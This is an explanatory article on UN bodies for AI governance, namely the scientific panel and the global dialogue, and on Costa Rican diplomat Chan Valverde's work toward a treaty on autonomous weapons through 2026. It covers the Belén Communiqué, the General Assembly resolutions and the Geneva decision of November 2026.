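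The New York meeting is set for 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides writing a summary, they must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Anything agreed there goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue, and on what terms, although the panel's current members have been appointed until February 2029.

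### Independence, speed, money and power

The conflict-of-interest rules are weaker than they look, because they require members to disclose conflicts but don't disqualify anyone. The resolution says donations must be disclosed publicly but doesn't say this about conflicts of interest, so outsiders can't easily check a complaint like Ukraine's. In its defence, the UN says that members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government, and that it doesn't review or approve their findings. The panel's size is probably a better safeguard, because one compromised member among 40 has little power over a report that needs only broad agreement.

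Speed is a more serious problem. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested reports from working groups every six months and special reports on urgent topics. The final text kept the annual cycle but let the panel publish briefs at any time, and the UN argues that regular assessments can give governments early warning. The panel plans briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It can work quickly, since its first report took only a few months, but it still has to wait for other people's research, which is often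 behind the technology too.

Neither body has a budget of its own, and the panel already depends on donors. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, and states that it could not have done its work without them. No AI company is on the list, so the worry that technology firms would pay for the panel has not come true so far. But three governments and one foundation are a narrow base for funding a report every year. Unpaid membership also favours experts at large universities and companies, which can spare staff more easily than small ones.

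Because the panel has no power over companies, it also can't demand to see an unreleased model or a developer's internal tests, which limits what it can find out. This limit matters more now that some leading developers, as the panel noted, hold back models they consider too risky. The panel's sources on Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, include Anthropic's own technical report and announcement.

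Defenders of the design reply that regulation was never the aim. Officials preparing the Geneva meeting said it would complement existing initiatives and not centralise governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that the dialogue responds to imbalances of power by giving smaller countries and civil society a place beside the states and firms that usually dominate. Stronger bodies would also have been unlikely to pass without a vote, since the United States objected even to bodies with no powers.

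Guterres evidently wants more than the panel and the dialogue provide. In Geneva he had already called for a global governance mechanism for AI. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The panel can describe risks but doesn't inspect AI systems, and the dialogue lets governments compare their rules without setting common ones.

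Guterres's deadline falls a few months after the New York dialogue, during the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. The "common understandings" could become a first piece of such a framework, but they would cover only priorities, and the resolution has no fallback if governments can't agree on them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

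## What has Chan Valverde done about autonomous weapons?

Speaking for Costa Rica, Chan Valverde has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in May 2025 she gave one of the opening speeches at the General Assembly's first meeting on the subject. States had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and Costa Rica was already calling for a ban in 2016, six years before she became ambassador.

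### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, needs no "further human intervention", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025). One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar with the right signal. A drone whose pilot picks the target is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that suggests targets for an officer to approve.

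Some of the best-known cases of harm involve software that supports human decisions, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 campaign groups, was referring to such software when it told the First Committee that AI had contributed to "immense harm" in recent wars. By August 2026, the coalition could also cite autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

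Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach. The treaty would prohibit weapons that armies cannot use in line with international humanitarian law, which requires them to tell civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons, for instance by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants the treaty to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably and those designed to attack people.

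Many governments describe the aim as "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on a definition. Suppose a soldier sends twenty drones into a marked area and can recall them only during the first minute. The soldier has some control, and a treaty would have to settle whether it is enough.

### Why some states looked beyond Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. The more than 60 UN members outside the convention may attend its expert group's meetings as observers but have no say in the decisions.

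The General Assembly has neither problem, and Chan Valverde knew that route from the Arms Trade Treaty. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes the Assembly's consultations as an attempt to advance slow-moving negotiations. But a majority vote there can't force the countries that build the weapons to join a treaty.

Costa Rica worked in both places. In Geneva, it co-sponsored a draft protocol to the convention with other Latin American states, the Philippines and several others. El Salvador was still promoting that draft in October 2025, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

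### The Belén conference

In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a two-day meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments near San José. The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023) reported that international organisations, campaign groups and experts also took part. It quoted the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, who urged a ban and asked whether one could tolerate "automatic calculations" replacing conscious decisions about human life.

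The result was the Belén Communiqué, named after the place where the delegates met. Representatives of 33 countries agreed to work together towards the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*. The communiqué is a political declaration, not a treaty, and it mainly served to put a whole region on record as supporting this two-tier approach. Later conferences in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria continued the effort.

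The government in San José organised the meeting. The Philippines attended as an observer and congratulated "Minister Solano and the Government of Costa Rica" in its Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippine Statement for the High-Level Segment*. Chan Valverde had been ambassador in New York for six months and has no documented role in the conference or the communiqué.

### Two days in New York

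In December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, the Austria-led resolution 78/241. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. A year later, resolution 79/62 called a meeting to discuss that report. Chan Valverde chaired the First Committee when resolution 79/62 went through it, and her job was to run the proceedings impartially.

The sponsors were careful not to present the meeting as a rival to the expert group in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) required the consultations to be "in full complementarity with" the group's work and, if possible, to follow one of its sessions. The Assembly invited the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, to brief the meeting. It gave delegates two days to discuss the report, including proposals the group had not examined in detail,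 but did not authorize them to negotiate.

Chan Valverde spoke in the opening session of the consultations, held on 12 and 13 May 2025, after video messages from Guterres and Spoljaric. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists her as speaking as chair of the First Committee, so her speech isn't evidence of Costa Rica's position. After the opening and a briefing by in den Bosch, delegates discussed the legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions in turn, and then the regional conferences.

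Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that Costa Rica spoke on its own behalf in five of the later sessions. It identifies these speakers only by country and title, but Costa Rica's speaker was a man in three of the sessions, so Chan Valverde did not give at least those three speeches. Costa Rica also hosted an evening reception with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

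Five weeks earlier, on 7 April, Ana Ávila, one of Chan Valverde's colleagues at the mission, presented the national position to the UN Disarmament Commission. She said Costa Rica (2025) wanted binding instruments to ensure meaningful human control over "these technologies". She was speaking about AI and other emerging technologies in general, so the request went beyond weapons.

Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They had jointly appealed for negotiations in October 2023, as Spoljaric recalled in the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). Campaigners told the meeting that more than 120 states had publicly supported a treaty (Stop Killer Robots (2025)). The United States, Russia, China and India also spoke.

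The meeting ended without a vote or a negotiated text. At least 96 states took part, and Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) judged that it had achieved its aim of widening the discussion and including delegations absent from Geneva. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that favours a treaty, but Malaysia's reaction supports its judgement. Malaysia, which has not joined the convention, told the First Committee in October that it welcomed the New York consultations.

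### What Chan Valverde asked for

Chan Valverde's term as committee chair ended in September 2025, and the next month she set out Costa Rica's position in two speeches to the committee. On 8 October she said that "time is running out" to adopt a binding instrument. She wanted prohibitions and regulations for systems that identify, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She argued that AI challenges people's ability to control life-and-death decisions and that militaries are automating without adequate rules. These remarks take up a few lines of the published speech, which is mostly about military spending, nuclear weapons and the protection of civilians (Costa Rica, 2025). She gave no deadline, although Guterres had been asking for a 2026 deadline.

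On 23 October, in the debate on conventional weapons, Chan Valverde raised autonomous weapons last, after explosive weapons in towns and the role of women in disarmament. She told the committee that Costa Rica (2025) wanted "legally binding instruments that prohibit fully autonomous weapons systems". She also asked for strict export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, and for rules on transparency and accountability. Her reason was that "decisions on the use of lethal force must never be delegated to algorithms".

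The two requests differ slightly. If a weapon's supervisor has no time to react, the weapon may lack meaningful human control without being "fully" autonomous, so the ban she requested in the second speech might not cover it. In that speech, she also didn't call for regulating other autonomous weapons. But she had only a few minutes to cover three subjects, so this was probably shorthand for the same policy.

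Both speeches asked for more than the draft resolution that Costa Rica was co-sponsoring at the time. Austria, Costa Rica and 19 other states sponsored that draft, document A/C.1/80/L.41, dated 14 October. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) called on the parties in Geneva to work towards completing "elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiations". It asked only for "further exchanges", not for another round of consultations in New York. It also noted Guterres's calls to "commence" negotiations on a treaty, whereas the 2024 resolution had noted his calls to "urgently conclude" them.

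The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/57, also drops international criminal law from the draft's list of bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders can stand trial for war crimes under that branch of law. The omission doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but it weakens the resolution on accountability, which is one of the main arguments for a treaty.

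| Resolution | What it did | First Committee vote | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Asked for a report on governments' views | 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions | Russia, India |
| 79/62 (2024) | Called two days of consultations in New York | 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions | Russia, North Korea |
| 80/57 (2025), from draft L.41 | Asked the Geneva group to work towards completing its text | 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions | Russia, United States |

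The full Assembly then adopted the first resolution by 152 votes to 4 and the second by 166 to 3. Support has stayed at about 160 states, and in October 2026 the committee's latest resolution received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities overstate support for a treaty, since none of the first three resolutions required states to negotiate one. The United States voted for the first two and, after a change of government, against the third. India went from voting against to abstaining in 2024.

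Costa Rica's wording changed again in April 2026, when Alfredo Pizarro, another of its diplomats in New York, told the Disarmament Commission that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control" (Costa Rica (2026)). Requiring the control to be verifiable is demanding, because the same drone may be able to run with or without a human operator, depending on its software, and an inspector who looked at it in a hangar could not tell which mode an army would use in battle.

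By August 2026, Chan Valverde had left the ambassador's post and was head of disarmament at Costa Rica's foreign ministry. In that role, she spoke on 24 August at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in Geneva. Her speech dealt with reporting and illicit trafficking and did not mention autonomous weapons (Costa Rica (2026)). Three days later she asked for guidance on how the treaty applies to uncrewed vessels and to designs for 3D-printed weapons (Costa Rica (2026)). Because a person can steer an uncrewed vessel remotely, this was at most a related subject.

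### Would a treaty help?

On 23 October, Chan Valverde used the moral argument that people should not leave a decision to kill to a machine. This argument does not depend on how well the machine performs. A related argument is that a court may struggle to find anyone to blame if a weapon, rather than a person, picks the wrong target.

The technical case depends on how well the weapons work. Peter Asaro presented it at the May consultations on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, in its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025). He argued that nobody yet has adequate methods for verifying such systems. Good data from war zones is scarce, and testing has to start again after each major software update because the update may break something. He also warned that a sensor error could set off an escalation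 faster than people could stop it.

The United States has long argued that autonomy can protect civilians. Its examples in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva group included munitions that disarm themselves and automated targeting that strikes more accurately than a person would. The sponsors of the New York resolutions accepted part of this argument, since the texts say that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians" in some circumstances. Asaro replied that accuracy doesn't make an attack lawful. A precise weapon can still hit the wrong person, and some targeting systems already produce lists faster than anyone can check them. The American argument can be true of some weapons and Asaro's of others, which is a reason to regulate many of them and ban fewer.

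Russia has maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, which is partly right. The General Assembly reaffirmed in 2024 that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with that law, so the first tier of a two-tier treaty would largely spell out an existing prohibition. The second tier would contain most of the new rules, because current law has no specific rule on how long a weapon may search for targets alone or how closely a person must supervise it.

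States also disagree about the forum. Russia told the First Committee in October 2025 that the Geneva group was the "optimal platform", and Singapore called it the appropriate one. India, explaining its vote in 2023, warned against duplicating the group's work and considered a treaty premature. Algeria wanted both Geneva and a treaty, saying in the same debate that the group should negotiate one and that states could not delay any longer. But governments that oppose binding rules have a reason to prefer Geneva, because they can veto them there.

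A treaty without the main military powers could still have some effect. Supporters point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the Geneva convention and which made the weapon less acceptable even to some countries that never joined. That precedent weakened in 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the ban. Chan Valverde told the First Committee that October that such withdrawals threatened to make banned weapons normal again. The withdrawals also suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hardest to keep in the countries that feel most threatened.

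### The decision of November 2026

In Geneva, the expert group finished its three-year mandate on time and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to a preparatory meeting (United Nations). Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The non-binding text was meant as a basis for negotiations, which only the convention's parties could approve at their review conference in November.

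*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked that conference for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept one, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

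Early on 21 November, after the talks ran into overtime, the parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". AFP reported that Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, so the two-tier idea remained. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing.

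The change of verb matters less than the absence of the phrase "a legally binding instrument". The General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it called the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2009, but it included that phrase. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the Geneva decision left open whether the new rules will bind anyone. Binding rules were Chan Valverde's main request in both of her October speeches. The parties have until 2028 to settle the question, and they will again need consensus.
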